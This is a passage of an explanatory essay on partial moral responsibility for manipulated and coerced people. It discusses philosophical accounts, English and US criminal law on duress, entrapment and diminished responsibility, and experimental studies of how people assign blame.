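This makes Dana's responsibility depend on how common implanted urges are, which is strange. Suppose she sends the file exactly when she has both the grudge and the urge, and that the two arise independently. If she has the grudge, the probability that she sends the file is the probability that somebody implants the urge, say 0.01. If she has the urge, it is the probability that she has the grudge, say 0.1. Her grudge therefore contributed 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.09. If implanted urges became as common as grudges, its contribution would be 0.5, and Dana would be more than five times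 as responsible, though nothing about her or her act had changed.

Beebee and Kaiserman accept that an agent's contribution depends on circumstances outside the agent's action, so driving munitions to the front may contribute a lot to a threat in one situation and little in another. This dependence may be tolerable in measuring how much several people contributed to an outcome, but it is much harder to accept in measuring how responsible Dana is for her own act.

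Kaiserman could keep the contribution account and use another measure. *Degrees of Causation*, by Braham and van Hees, derives one from an index of voting power. In effect, it compares how many minimally sufficient sets each cause belongs to. Kaiserman objects that the drunkenness and the rain would then have contributed equally to the crash, however drunk the driver was, because they belong to the same single set. For the same reason, Dana's urge and her grudge would get equal shares whatever their strength. *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, by Bernstein, argues that leading theories of causation can't capture the morally important differences between contributions.

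Perhaps we should choose a measure of causal contribution to suit its purpose. *Graded causation and moral responsibility* treats the choice as conceptual engineering and assesses concepts of graded causation by how well they fit the role that causation plays in responsibility. This seems reasonable for deciding how much each of several companies should pay for environmental damage. It helps Kaiserman less, because causal contributions are supposed to explain how responsible Dana is, and they can't do that if we choose the measure by first deciding how responsible she is.

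### Dana on the contribution and difficulty views

On both views, Dana is fully responsible when she sends the file under threat. Her ratio is 1, and the contribution of her reasons is also 1 if the threat and her other reasons were enough to make her send it.

In the nagging case, Dana's responsibility on Kaiserman's view depends on why she gives in. If she sends the file to stop the phone ringing, she acts on a reason, though not a very good one, and Kaiserman would not reduce her responsibility. If she is so worn out that her reasons alone would not have been enough to make her send it, her tiredness is a further cause and her responsibility falls. The difficulty view reduces her responsibility in both cases, provided that refusing had become harder.

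The contribution account has a clear advantage if the implanted urge did not help cause Dana's act. Dana is then fully responsible, though her ratio is still 0.5. Coates and Swenson could reach the same verdict by applying their rule about the actual causal chain and ignoring the urge. But they would first have to find out what caused her act, and Kaiserman's account starts with that question.

If Dana never calls to check on the impostor, the accomplice waiting to answer her call is also a back-up who had no effect on what she did. He would have made the truth harder to discover, but she was exactly as careless as she would have been without him. She should get the extra mitigation for a well-hidden lie only if she makes the call.

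The two views disagree most if the caller both implants the dislike and dulls Dana's concern for clients' secrets. On Coates and Swenson's view, the dulled concern reduces her blame. On Kaiserman's account, she is fully responsible if the reasons her new values gave her were enough to make her send it. She is less responsible only if her dulled concern was a separate cause, just as Betty is less responsible only if her pathology was a separate cause.

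## How criminal law grades coerced, entrapped and impaired offenders

A court has to decide whether to convict Dana and, if it does, how severely to punish her. It doesn't have to work out whether her responsibility is 0.6 or 0.65. Suppose that sending the file is a crime in England. The deceived Dana may have a defence, because many crimes require a guilty state of mind and she thought the caller was entitled to the file. The other three Danas knew what they were doing, and a court would almost certainly convict them. Their excuses would count only at sentencing.

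### Duress and the person of reasonable firmness

Duress is a defence for someone who commits a crime because of a threat. In England and Wales it requires a threat of death or serious injury to the defendant, a close relative or someone for whose safety the defendant would reasonably feel responsible. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), in *Defences* (2018), its guidance for prosecutors, takes two questions from the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Graham*:

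1. Did the defendant act because something he reasonably believed the other person had said or done gave him good cause to fear death or serious injury?
2. Would a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing the defendant's characteristics, have responded in the same way?

Once there is enough evidence of duress for a jury to consider, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If it can't, the defendant is acquitted. The threat to Dana's job fails at the first question, however badly she needs the job.

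The second question, like Coates and Swenson's view, concerns how hard the threat was to resist, but for an imagined person rather than the defendant. Jurors may take account of age and sex, and sometimes of pregnancy, serious physical disability or recognised mental illness. They may not take account of low intelligence, or of being easily pressured unless this results from a mental illness, impairment or psychiatric condition. So if two people find the same threat equally hard to resist, only the one with a diagnosis can ask the jury to consider that difficulty. A model jury direction from the Judicial Commission of NSW, in Australia, describes duress as "not a concession to individual frailty".

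This makes more sense on the quality-of-will view, because someone who gives in to a threat that would have moved almost anyone shows no unusual disregard for the victim, while someone who gives in to a weak threat may. It makes little sense if duress excuses people because they had less control.

In *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), the House of Lords, then the highest court for English criminal appeals, narrowed the defence. Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. Her boyfriend, Sullivan, had a reputation for violence and, according to Hasan, had talked about three murders he had recently committed. Hasan said Sullivan ambushed him outside his home and threatened to harm him and his family unless he stole the contents of a safe. A second man, who said he had a gun, drove him to the house. Hasan broke in with a knife but couldn't open the safe.

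The trial judge told the jury to consider whether threats had driven Hasan to act, whether they would have driven a reasonable person of his age and background to do the same, whether he could have avoided the crime without harm to his family, and whether he had voluntarily put himself in a situation where he knew such threats were likely. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to nine years in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, but the House of Lords restored it.

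After *Hasan*, a defendant's belief in the threat must be reasonable as well as genuine. If he doesn't expect the threatened harm almost immediately, a court will usually conclude that he could have gone to the police. He also loses the defence if he associated with criminals and foresaw, or should have foreseen, that they might compel him by threats of violence. This applies even if he didn't foresee what kind of crime they would demand. Lord Bingham, quoted in e-lawresources' *R v Hasan [2005] 2 WLR 709*, says that such a person "has voluntarily surrendered his will to the domination of another".

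Coates and Swenson reason similarly about the man who ties himself to a chair to get out of an obligation. But the rule in *Hasan* is harsher, since it also covers someone who never saw the danger. His earlier fault was choosing his company carelessly, yet he has no defence to burglary. The House of Lords also wanted the rule to discourage people from associating with known criminals.

Baroness Hale agreed with the result in *Hasan*, but she thought a defendant who exposed himself to threats should lose the defence of duress only if he foresaw that he might be forced to commit crimes. She was thinking partly of women who live with violent men. A woman may know that her husband will use threats to make her do the housework, and Hale thought this knowledge shouldn't deprive her of the defence if he used the same threats to make her shoplift.

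### The exclusion of murder

In *R v Howe* (1987), the House of Lords held that duress is never a defence to murder in English law, for either the killer or an accomplice. Howe and another man, Bannister, had taken part in two killings and said they were afraid of the man who had ordered them. Lord Hailsham reasoned that an innocent person's life is at least as valuable as one's own, so a person who kills to save himself cannot claim to have chosen the lesser of two evils.

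That argument is about how wrong the killing was and leaves open whether the killer might have an excuse. According to the CPS guidance, the crucial question in duress is whether to excuse the defendant, not whether his act was justified. *Killing Under Duress* (1989) criticises the judges in *Howe* for relying on too simple an idea of duress. Some acts under duress are justified and others are merely excusable, and only some of the excuses deny that the person was fully responsible. A man who shoots a stranger because a gang is holding his daughter may know what he is doing and be fully in control of himself. If we excuse him, we do so because we can't reasonably demand that he let her die.

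In 2006 the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, proposed making duress a full defence to murder if the threat was of death or life-threatening harm. It rejected a partial defence because, according to its *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025), the law shouldn't stigmatise someone for doing what an ordinary person of reasonable fortitude might have done. Jonathan Rogers, a legal scholar, objected that anyone who kills intentionally decides that one innocent life is worth more than another, which nobody has the right to do. William Wilson suggested a separate offence that would record the killer's responsibility without calling him a murderer or requiring a life sentence. The government didn't adopt the Commission's proposal.

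The present rule has some strange consequences. English law counts a killing as murder even if the killer intended only serious injury. Suppose a gunman will shoot you unless you break a stranger's leg. If the stranger survives, duress may be a complete defence. If he dies of the injury, duress is no defence and the judge must sentence you to life imprisonment, although the threat, your reasons and your self-control were the same. Duress is also a defence to conspiring to murder someone but not to attempting it. It is hard to believe that people's responsibility changes at these points.

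### Entrapment and the state's share in the crime

In 1984 Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines containing photographs of nude boys. This was legal at the time, but Congress soon made it a crime to receive such material by post. Government investigators found Jacobson's name on the seller's mailing list. For more than two years they wrote to him, posing as five invented organisations and a pen pal. In some of the letters they claimed to be campaigners against censorship. Finally he ordered an illegal magazine, and the police arrested him.

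The US Supreme Court overturned Jacobson's conviction by five votes to four in *Jacobson v United States* (1992). Under US federal law, the prosecution has to prove that an entrapped defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. The majority held that he had to be disposed to commit it before government agents first approached him, and that a legal purchase didn't prove he was disposed to break the law. The government's own campaign might have made him willing by the time he placed his order. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, pointed out that he had accepted both of the investigators' offers to sell him illegal material. She thought it was enough if he was willing when they first suggested the crime.

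Of the rules in this area, the American rule on entrapment comes closest to the view that a manipulated origin removes responsibility. Nobody threatened Jacobson or impaired his judgement, yet he could escape conviction because his willingness to break the law might have come from someone else. But American courts allow this defence only when the manipulator is a government agent. If a private acquaintance had sent the same letters, they would have affected Jacobson in the same way, but he would have had no defence. None of the philosophical accounts of manipulation explains that difference, so the rule must be at least partly about how a government may treat its citizens.

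Entrapment is not a defence in England, but a judge can stop a prosecution as an abuse of the court's process. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords considered two cases together. In the first, an undercover officer telephoned Looseley to ask for heroin, which he readily supplied, and the Lords upheld his conviction. In the second, officers sold a man cheap cigarettes and pressed him over several weeks to find them heroin. The Lords thought his trial judge had been right to stop the prosecution.

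Under *Looseley*, judges mainly ask whether the police did more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime. They consider why the police suspected the defendant, how much they pressed him and how vulnerable he was. His disposition to offend doesn't decide the question, because it can't make unacceptable police conduct acceptable. A judge can therefore stop a case without deciding that the defendant was any less to blame.

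If the caller who nagged Dana had been an undercover officer, an American prosecutor would have had to show that she was disposed to leak files before he first called. Her grudge wouldn't prove this, since many people dislike a client without betraying him, and her ten refusals would count in her favour. An English judge would focus more on the officer's conduct, including why he had called a clerk eleven times.

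### From *Dingwall* to the modern test

In the seventeenth century, the English judge Matthew Hale accepted that people can be partly insane but thought that partial insanity excused nobody. George Mackenzie, a Scottish lawyer of the same period, argued instead that if complete madness removes punishment, then by "the rule of proportions" a lesser disturbance should reduce it. Scottish juries later achieved something like this by convicting such defendants and recommending them for royal mercy.

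In the Scottish case *HM Advocate v Dingwall* (1867), Lord Deas told the jury that they could convict Dingwall of culpable homicide (Scotland's equivalent of manslaughter) rather than murder, because his state of mind was an extenuating circumstance even though he wasn't insane. England had no such defence until Parliament passed the Homicide Act 1957.

The English case *R v Campbell* shows why people wanted a partial defence. Campbell killed a hitchhiker, and evidence on appeal showed that epileptic seizures had damaged his frontal lobes and substantially impaired his ability to control his emotions, process information and appreciate the significance of what he did. It seems too harsh to treat him like any other killer, but too lenient to let him off completely.

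Parliament rewrote the defence of diminished responsibility in 2009. The defence now requires that the defendant had an abnormality of mental functioning that arose from a recognised medical condition. The abnormality must have substantially impaired his ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgement or control himself, and it must help explain the killing by causing it or contributing significantly to it. If the defence succeeds, he is convicted of manslaughter instead of murder.

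The part about impaired abilities closely resembles the difficulty view, with understanding and judgement corresponding to receptivity and self-control to reactivity. The part about explaining the killing resembles Kaiserman's view, since an impairment that contributed nothing to the killing, such as a dormant compulsion, gives no defence. By contrast, the English offence of infanticide, which can also serve as a defence to murder, covers a mother who kills her child of under 12 months while her mind is disturbed because she has not fully recovered from childbirth. According to the Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026), nobody has to show that the disturbance caused the killing.

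Psychologists replaced Sally's kind values overnight, but she would fail both parts of the test for diminished responsibility. She could reason and control herself, and being reprogrammed is not a recognised medical condition. A court would convict her of murder and sentence her to life in prison. It would do the same to Natalie, who was changed by a storm, unless doctors could identify a condition that impaired her in one of the ways the test requires.

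The requirement of a medical condition may have made the defence harder to use. Ronnie Mackay and Barry Mitchell found that prosecutors accepted the plea in 56.7% of 90 cases under the new law, compared with 77.1% of 157 cases in an earlier study, though they urged caution about the comparison. Critics quoted by the Law Commission complain that abused women who kill their abusers must present themselves as mentally ill to use the defence, even though their reactions may have been normal responses to abuse.

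Diminished responsibility applies only to murder because murder carries a mandatory life sentence. For any other crime, the judge can give a less responsible offender a shorter sentence. The Law Commission now proposes to apply the same reasoning within murder by dividing it into two degrees. First-degree murder would require an intention to kill and would keep the mandatory sentence. A successful partial defence would reduce it to "murder with a partial defence". Second-degree murder, for killers who intended only serious injury, would have neither the mandatory sentence nor the partial defences.

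Victor Tadros criticised a similar proposal in 2006. He asked why, if provocation makes one killer less culpable, it should not also reduce another killer's offence to a lesser one. The Commission can answer that the second killer will still get a lighter sentence, but the name of his crime won't reflect his reduced blame. The consultation on these proposals closed on 30 September 2026. Rozenberg, in *Murder, she wrote*, reports that a paper on defences and sentencing will follow in summer 2027, with final recommendations expected in 2028.

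### Morse's middle verdict

Stephen Morse, an American professor of law and psychiatry, thinks the partial excuse should cover every crime. In *Diminished Rationality, Diminished Responsibility* (2003), he proposes a verdict of "guilty but partially responsible". A jury could return it if the defendant's capacity for rationality was substantially diminished, through no fault of his own, and this affected his crime. Legislators would set the reduction in punishment. The English judge James Fitzjames Stephen had suggested a similar verdict in 1883 for defendants whose insanity diminished their self-control.

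The best argument for Morse's proposal is that a thief or an arsonist can be impaired in the same way as a killer. If impairment reduces blame, it should do so for all three, and a defendant shouldn't have to rely on a sympathetic judge. A verdict would also record publicly that the defendant was less responsible, which a shorter sentence might not.

One objection is that juries might apply such a broad standard inconsistently. English experience gives this some support. The Law Commission said in 2004 that the old law of diminished responsibility was "chaos" and its outcomes a "lottery", although that law's wording was unusually vague and Morse's test could be clearer. Jurors who couldn't agree on guilt might also compromise on the middle verdict.

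A fixed sentence reduction also raises a public safety problem, because the impairment that reduces an offender's blame may make him more likely to offend again, and he would be released sooner. That risk has little to do with what he deserves, but a legislature can't ignore it.

The English scholars Bob Sullivan, Hans Crombag and John Child want instead to abolish the mandatory life sentence and have judges consider loss of control, the partial defence that replaced provocation, at sentencing. They argue that a judge can reflect many degrees of impaired rationality, whereas Morse's verdict adds only one step between full responsibility and acquittal. They are probably right that sentencing is more precise, but judges with that much freedom may also differ more from one another.

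Even Morse's verdict would be little help to most manipulated people. The impostor and the blackmailer both rely on Dana's rationality. In the nagging case, Dana might claim that she was worn out, but the effect of two weeks of irritating calls would hardly count as a substantial loss of rational capacity.

### Offenders under a trafficker's control

Traffickers sometimes make their victims commit crimes, such as tending cannabis plants. A victim may have no money or passport and owe the trafficker a large debt, but not have faced the kind of immediate threat that the defence of duress requires. Section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives such people a separate defence in England and Wales.

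An adult must show that someone compelled her to commit the crime, that the compulsion resulted from slavery or exploitation, and that a reasonable person in her situation would have had no realistic alternative. A child need not show compulsion, only that the crime was a direct consequence of slavery or exploitation and that a reasonable person in the same situation would have done the same. In both cases, the reasonable person is assumed to share the defendant's age, sex, and any physical or mental illness or disability.

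The adult rule resembles the difficulty view, although it measures difficulty by a reasonable person's options. The rule for children puts more weight on where the act came from. Neither rule covers the many serious offences the Act lists, including murder and robbery. A trafficked woman whose captors make her rob a shop has to rely on the defence of duress, even if she had as little choice as she would have had if made to tend cannabis.

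Courts have interpreted the defence both generously and strictly. In *R v MK* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that defendants need only produce some evidence for it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In *R v Brecani* (2021), it held that jurors could not hear that government caseworkers had found the defendant to be a trafficking victim, because the caseworkers were not expert witnesses. Brecani, who was 17 when he became involved in supplying cocaine, had to rely on other evidence of his exploitation.

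Victims of domestic abuse have no equivalent defence unless their abuse also amounts to slavery or exploitation. According to research cited by the Law Commission, most women convicted in England and Wales under joint enterprise, the law on crimes committed with others, had played only a peripheral part in the violence, and many had not been at the scene. Abuse and coercive control often leave such women unable to withdraw from a partner's crime or cooperate with an investigation, and prosecutors may then portray their presence as encouragement.

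### The trial of Patricia Hearst

Members of the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small revolutionary group, kidnapped 19-year-old Patricia Hearst from her California home in February 1974. They kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks, threatened her and lectured her on their politics. About ten weeks after the kidnapping, she helped them rob a bank in San Francisco. In a recording, she announced that she had joined the group willingly.

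At Hearst's federal trial in 1976, her lawyers argued that she had robbed the bank in fear for her life. They also called psychiatrists who compared her treatment to the indoctrination of prisoners of war. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because a woman who acts out of fear of her captors still has her own values, while one they have converted may act because she believes in their cause. Either might reduce her blame, but American law recognised only the first as a defence.

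The prosecution emphasised what Hearst did a month after the robbery. She was waiting alone in a van while two members of the group struggled with staff at a sports shop in Los Angeles. She could have driven away, but she fired a gun to help them escape. The jury convicted her, and a judge sentenced her to seven years. President Carter commuted her sentence after she had served about 22 months, and President Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

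If Hearst was only afraid, her case is an extreme version of the threat to Dana. If her captors changed her values, her case is closer to Sally's, though the change took weeks and she may have cooperated with some of it. In that case, Talbert would allow the robbery victims to blame her for the contempt she showed them, while Mele would ask whether her captors had bypassed her capacity to accept or reject what they taught her.

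After the trial, the law professor Richard Delgado proposed a defence for people who commit crimes because of coercive persuasion, arguing that the guilty state of mind belonged to their captors. Joshua Dressler replied that there was no good reason to stop with brainwashing, since poverty and a violent upbringing also shape people without their consent. Pereboom also extends the reasoning from manipulated people to everyone else, but Dressler did so to argue against excusing manipulated people. Legislators could limit the defence to cases of captivity and physical abuse, though they would be relying partly on what juries can recognise.

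### Coercion at sentencing

Most coerced offenders can hope only for a lighter sentence. The English sentencing guideline for theft places a person who became involved "through coercion, intimidation or exploitation" in the lowest category of culpability, unless other features of the case indicate higher culpability. This could help someone in Dana's position even if the threat was only to her job. Since 2024, judges in England and Wales have also had to treat a murder victim's repeated controlling or coercive behaviour towards the killer as a mitigating factor.

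American federal judges consult the advisory US Sentencing Guidelines. For decades, section 5K2.12 of the guidelines let judges reduce the sentence of an offender who acted under "serious coercion, blackmail or duress" that fell short of a full defence. The size of the reduction depended on how reasonable the offender's conduct was, how proportionate it was to the pressure, and how much less harmful it would have been if the circumstances had been as the offender believed. Ordinarily the pressure had to involve a threat of physical injury, substantial damage to property or something similar. Personal financial difficulties didn't qualify.

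The Sentencing Commission deleted this provision, effective November 2025, along with almost all the others that authorised departures from the recommended range. Judges can still reduce a coerced offender's sentence, because federal law requires them to consider the circumstances of the offence and the history of the offender, and the Commission said that they could still rely on the same facts. But they no longer have specific instructions on when and how far to do so. A judge may now find it easier to give some weight to the threat against Dana's job, though another may give it none.

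### Deterrence, proof and desert

A refusal to recognise a defence is poor evidence that an offender deserves full blame, because the law may refuse it for practical reasons. If English courts accepted threats to a person's job as duress, a criminal gang could protect its employees from prosecution by threatening to dismiss them. The Law Commission wanted defendants to prove duress in murder cases partly because duress is easy to invent and hard to disprove. Andrew Ashworth replied that an innocent defendant may find it just as hard to prove a threat heard only by him and the person who made it. The two sides could disagree about this rule even if they agreed about what someone who kills under duress deserves.

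Sentencing gives somewhat better evidence of degrees of responsibility because judges can reduce a sentence for coercion without acquitting the offender. But a sentence also reflects the harm done, the need to protect the public and the wish to deter others, so a sentence half as long doesn't mean the offender was half as responsible.

The strongest evidence against treating blame as all or nothing is that officials in different systems have kept finding ways to treat some guilty people as less blameworthy. Scottish juries recommended mercy before Lord Deas let them convict of a lesser crime, and Carter shortened Hearst's sentence after a jury had rejected her defence. This evidence doesn't favour one account of degrees over the others, and it has little bearing on Sally's case. Legislators who agreed with Mele that she was innocent might still refuse her a defence, because a jury would have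 great trouble distinguishing her from a killer who lied about having been kind the day before.

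## How people judge manipulated agents in experiments

Psychologists can ask people about blame alone, whereas courts must also consider deterrence and proof. Psychologists can also change one detail of a story to see whether people's answers change. These experiments matter to philosophy because several arguments about manipulation begin with a claim about how we intuitively judge a case, and that claim may be wrong.

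### Wanting to do what the hijackers demand

The experiment closest to Dana's situation is about a man forced to do something he may already want to do. In *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) wrote a story in which Bill, on holiday, finds proof that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. In some versions he decides to kill Frank, and in others he decides to forgive them both. On the flight home, hijackers order Bill to shoot Frank. He does so in every version, but in some he wants Frank dead and feels no reluctance, while in others he is horrified.

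The story also varied how much choice Bill had:

- Moderate pressure: there are three nervous hijackers, troops have surrounded the plane, and Bill thinks he might be able to resist.
- High pressure: there are eight hijackers, four of them pointing machine guns at Bill. If he refuses, they will kill him, Frank and ten other passengers.
- Drug: the hijackers inject Bill with a "compliance drug". He watches his hand aim and fire the gun without any sense of moving it.

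In the first experiment, 72 students read a version with moderate or high pressure. In the second, another 48 read one of these or a version with the drug. They rated their agreement with the statement "Bill is responsible for Frank's death" from 1 to 7, with these average results:

| | Bill wants to kill Frank | Bill doesn't want to |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate pressure | 5.49 | 4.38 |
| High pressure | 4.81 | 3.11 |
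| Drug | 3.25 | 2.25 |

A separate group read a version without hijackers, in which Bill bought a gun and shot Frank in the street. They gave him an average of 6.44.

People held the willing Bill more responsible at every level of pressure, as the quality-of-will view predicts. The difference was largest under high pressure, where shooting Frank was arguably right, since twelve people would have died instead of one if Bill had refused. The difficulty view has trouble explaining this, because wanting Frank dead didn't make it any easier for Bill to refuse.

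But the willing Bill's rating also fell as the hijackers' pressure rose, even though he wanted to kill Frank just as much each time. So people seem to care about both attitude and control.

The strangest result came from the drug case. Bill's wish played no part in moving his hand, so on Kaiserman's account he isn't responsible whether he wanted Frank dead or not. Yet the students rated the willing Bill a full point more responsible. Woolfolk and colleagues suggest that they may have held him responsible for wanting the death, since that was still under his control. He had also decided to commit murder before anyone hijacked the plane, and some students may have blamed him for that. Only about eight students read each version in the second experiment, and the willing Bill's 3.25 is below the midpoint of the scale. So the students didn't quite hold the drugged Bill responsible, but they judged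 him more harshly when he wanted Frank dead than when he was horrified.

Dana's grudge would probably count against her in the same way, even under threat. But before the call, she had no plan to leak the file, and Woolfolk and colleagues leave open whether a fleeting wish to hurt someone counts as much as a settled one.

Control also seems to matter when nobody shows any ill will. In Martin and Cushman (2016), participants judged people who did the right thing but accidentally caused harm. They assigned relatively more punishment to those who had chosen to do the right thing than to those who had been forced to. This is hard to explain on the quality-of-will view, because choosing to do the right thing shows at least as much goodwill as being made to do it.

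### Dr Z's plan

Pereboom thinks we excuse Plum because factors beyond his control produced his act. Many compatibilists think we excuse manipulated people because we imagine that the manipulation has damaged their ability to think or choose. Sripada tested these explanations in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011) by giving 240 people a story about another Bill, who hates a woman called Mrs White, calmly considers what to do and kills her.

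Half the participants read that Dr Z, an expert at indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as an infant and planned his childhood so that he would want to kill Mrs White. The others read that a family adopted Bill before Dr Z could start, and that he came to hate Mrs White by chance. In the second group, 91% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% in the first.

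Participants also said whether Bill had been misinformed and whether the killing reflected who he really was. Their answers accounted statistically for 82% of the effect of Dr Z's plan on their judgements about free will, and the remaining effect was not significant. Sripada concludes that people were responding to damage, as compatibilists say, and not to Bill's lack of ultimate control.

That conclusion is too strong. One of the statements about Bill's real self included "Bill killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Nobody who read the adoption story could sensibly agree, since Dr. Z never did anything to that Bill. So the answers partly measured whether Bill had been manipulated. People may also have decided first that Bill was unfree and then inferred that the killing didn't reflect his real self. Bjornsson's *Outsourcing the Deep Self* cites critics who think that Sripada misused the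 statistical method or that his model makes the wrong predictions.

A second study gives better evidence because it added a paragraph to the story of Dr Z's plan, explaining that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and was not acting on an irresistible impulse. This time, 66% of 120 new participants said he killed her of his own free will. This counts against the claim that a manipulated origin is enough to make someone seem unfree. But 66% is still well below 91%, which fits Todd's more modest claim that manipulation reduces blame.

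Mele could accept this result too. Dr Z began with an infant, who had no adult values to replace, so this Bill is more like the Plum with the rigorous upbringing than like Sally. Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, asked more directly whether people care about an agent's history. Across three experiments, a substantial number of participants did not hold previously manipulated agents responsible. Participants' judgements that these agents had less free will explained the difference in responsibility judgements, while judgements that the agents had become different people did not.

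This makes it less likely that Sally seems innocent only because we are thinking of her as she was before the change. But saying that people excuse her because she seems less free explains little, since it leaves open why she seems less free.

Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four stories about Plum on ordinary people. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports that responsibility ratings differed significantly across all four stories, and that only direct manipulation brought them below the midpoint. A brain tumour also reduced responsibility ratings less than a human manipulator did. Unlike Pereboom, ordinary people apparently see relevant differences between these cases. Pereboom can reply that they are inconsistent, but he then needs an argument for treating the cases alike that doesn't depend on people's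 intuitions about them.

### A famine caused on purpose

If people excuse someone more for being manipulated by another person than for having a tumour, perhaps the manipulator's intention matters. Phillips and Shaw tested this in *Manipulating morality* by giving 78 people a story in which a government destroys its country's farm machinery and food stores, leaving people hungry. A group of industrial workers hear on the news that a village has food, and they raid it, killing innocent people. In one version the government causes the shortage to provoke the attack, and in the other it does so by accident. The workers know nothing about this and are equally hungry in both versions.

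On a seven-point scale, participants gave the workers an average blame rating of 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when it was deliberate. In both versions, the workers had the same reasons, showed the villagers the same contempt and would have found it equally hard to hold back. So none of the theories concerned only with the workers explains the difference. Waller's view does, because only the deliberate version includes someone who intends the workers to attack.

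In a second study, 334 people read that the government wanted the workers to attack a particular village. The workers' average blame was 3.89 when they attacked that village and 4.27 when they attacked a different one. The government's blame hardly changed.

This resembles the bungled killing of Henry, in which Sally has no excuse under Waller's conditions. Participants did seem to excuse the workers slightly less. But the difference of 0.38 is small, and another detail in the story could explain it. The workers heard that one village had food, but they raided a different village on the opposite side of the country. Hunger explains that choice less well, so people might blame them more regardless of what the government had planned.

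Phillips and Shaw attribute the effect to a belief about causation. They think people see the government as controlling the workers when the workers do exactly what it intends. Their later studies indicate that neither shifting blame to the government nor a difference in the pressure the workers seemed to face explains the effect.

### Building up manipulation one step at a time

Murray and Lombrozo tested which part of manipulation matters most. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using six stories. In one story, something falls from the top of a Manhattan skyscraper into a cup of coffee. A businessman jumps up and knocks over his table, and Cedric, sitting opposite, falls backwards and dies. In the version with the least manipulation, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut. In the version with the most, a tourist who wants Cedric dead drops a pill that makes the businessman desperate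 to kill someone.

Participants rated the businessman's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role, and the experimenters averaged the four ratings. His average rating did not change significantly when a clumsy tourist replaced the pigeon, when the tourist dropped the nut on purpose, or when the tourist foresaw what the businessman would do. It fell when the tourist acted with certain intentions. The table gives average ratings across the six stories when both the businessman and the second person intend the death.

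| What changes about the first person, such as the tourist | Rating before the change | Rating after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to make the second person act | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Also bypasses the second person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Each row comes from a different experiment. The 4.87 in the second row and the 5.42 in the third came from essentially the same stories, so asking a different group of people moved the average by 0.55. That is about as large as the effect of intending the death, which makes the exact size of the smaller effects doubtful. The effect of bypassing, at 1.79, is much harder to dismiss.

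Bypassing therefore seems to excuse people more than any other feature of manipulation. English courts, by contrast, excuse some people who act under threats but would convict Sally.

Mele would welcome the result, but it doesn't show that people care about bypassing for its own sake. The drug gave the businessman a desperate urge to kill, and Murray and Lombrozo acknowledge that an implanted desire usually has to be much stronger than a person's other desires to affect what he does. Participants may have excused him because the urge was hard to resist. The quality-of-will view can explain some of the difference too. In the version without the drug, he killed Cedric, a stranger, to avoid a splash of hot coffee, which shows extreme disregard for him. A better test would compare an implanted urge with an equally strong natural one.

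The businessman's intention also lowered the tourist's rating. When the tourist meant to make the businessman jump, people rated the tourist's responsibility at 5.43 if the businessman merely foresaw the death and 4.95 if he intended it (again averaging over all six stories). The businessman can't have influenced what the tourist had already done. So some of the reduction in a manipulated person's rating may come from being one of two people who acted intentionally. The first person's part reduced the second person's rating significantly more than the second's reduced the first's only in the experiments with bypassing.

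Murray and Lombrozo think people judge responsibility partly by how dependably the outcome is connected with each person's intentions. Someone who intends an outcome will often find another way to achieve it if the first attempt fails. The tourist's plan therefore makes the death depend more on the tourist's intentions and less on the businessman's. Deery and Nahmias use nearly the same idea to explain why Diana is the source of what Ernie does.

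In these experiments, when the second person intended the death, his average rating fell below the midpoint only if the first person had bypassed his reasoning. Determinism doesn't involve bypassing, so Murray and Lombrozo argue that these judgements don't support Pereboom's argument. Todd's argument requires only a reduction in blame, and there were smaller reductions without bypassing. But those reductions depended on another person's intentions, which determinism doesn't involve either.

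### Carrying out someone else's decision

People may blame someone less for carrying out a decision than for making it, even if nobody was manipulated. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues asked 144 people about an oil spill modelled on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. One company made the decisions about installing a faulty rig, a second installed it and a third owned it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average blame was 78.81 for the company that decided, 60.80 for the installer and 46.49 for the owner.

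The company that made the decisions had also failed to start a safety system that would have prevented the spill, which could explain some of its extra blame. Still, Gantman and colleagues found another sign that people judge those who carry out decisions differently from those who make them. As in earlier studies, participants blamed deciders for a bad side effect more than they praised them for a good one, but this difference did not appear for those who carried out the decisions.

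In experiments by Neeru Paharia and colleagues, people assigned less moral responsibility to someone who did harm through another person than to someone who did it directly. So if the caller gets Dana to leak the file instead of stealing it himself, people may blame him less too, even though manipulating Dana adds a second victim.

Orders may also change how an act feels to the person who carries it out. Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016) had participants harm one another with mild electric shocks or small financial losses, either by choice or on an experimenter's orders. A tone followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay. They judged the delay longer when following orders, which psychologists treat as a sign that people feel less in control of the result. People can feel less in control without actually having less control, so anyone proposing a theory of responsibility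 has to decide which of the two matters.

### From ratings to desert

The businessman's average responsibility rating of 3.63 could have come from most people giving him an intermediate rating, or from some judging him fully responsible and others not responsible at all. The individual ratings were widely spread, so the average can't show whether ordinary people believe in degrees of responsibility.

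The participants were mostly American students and online workers judging strangers. Kupfer (2026) argues in *Mental states* that how much weight people give to a wrongdoer's intentions depends on their culture and their relationship to the wrongdoer. For example, people give more weight to evidence that an act was unintentional when the wrongdoer is a relative. Dana's sister might therefore judge her differently than her client would, even if both knew the same facts.

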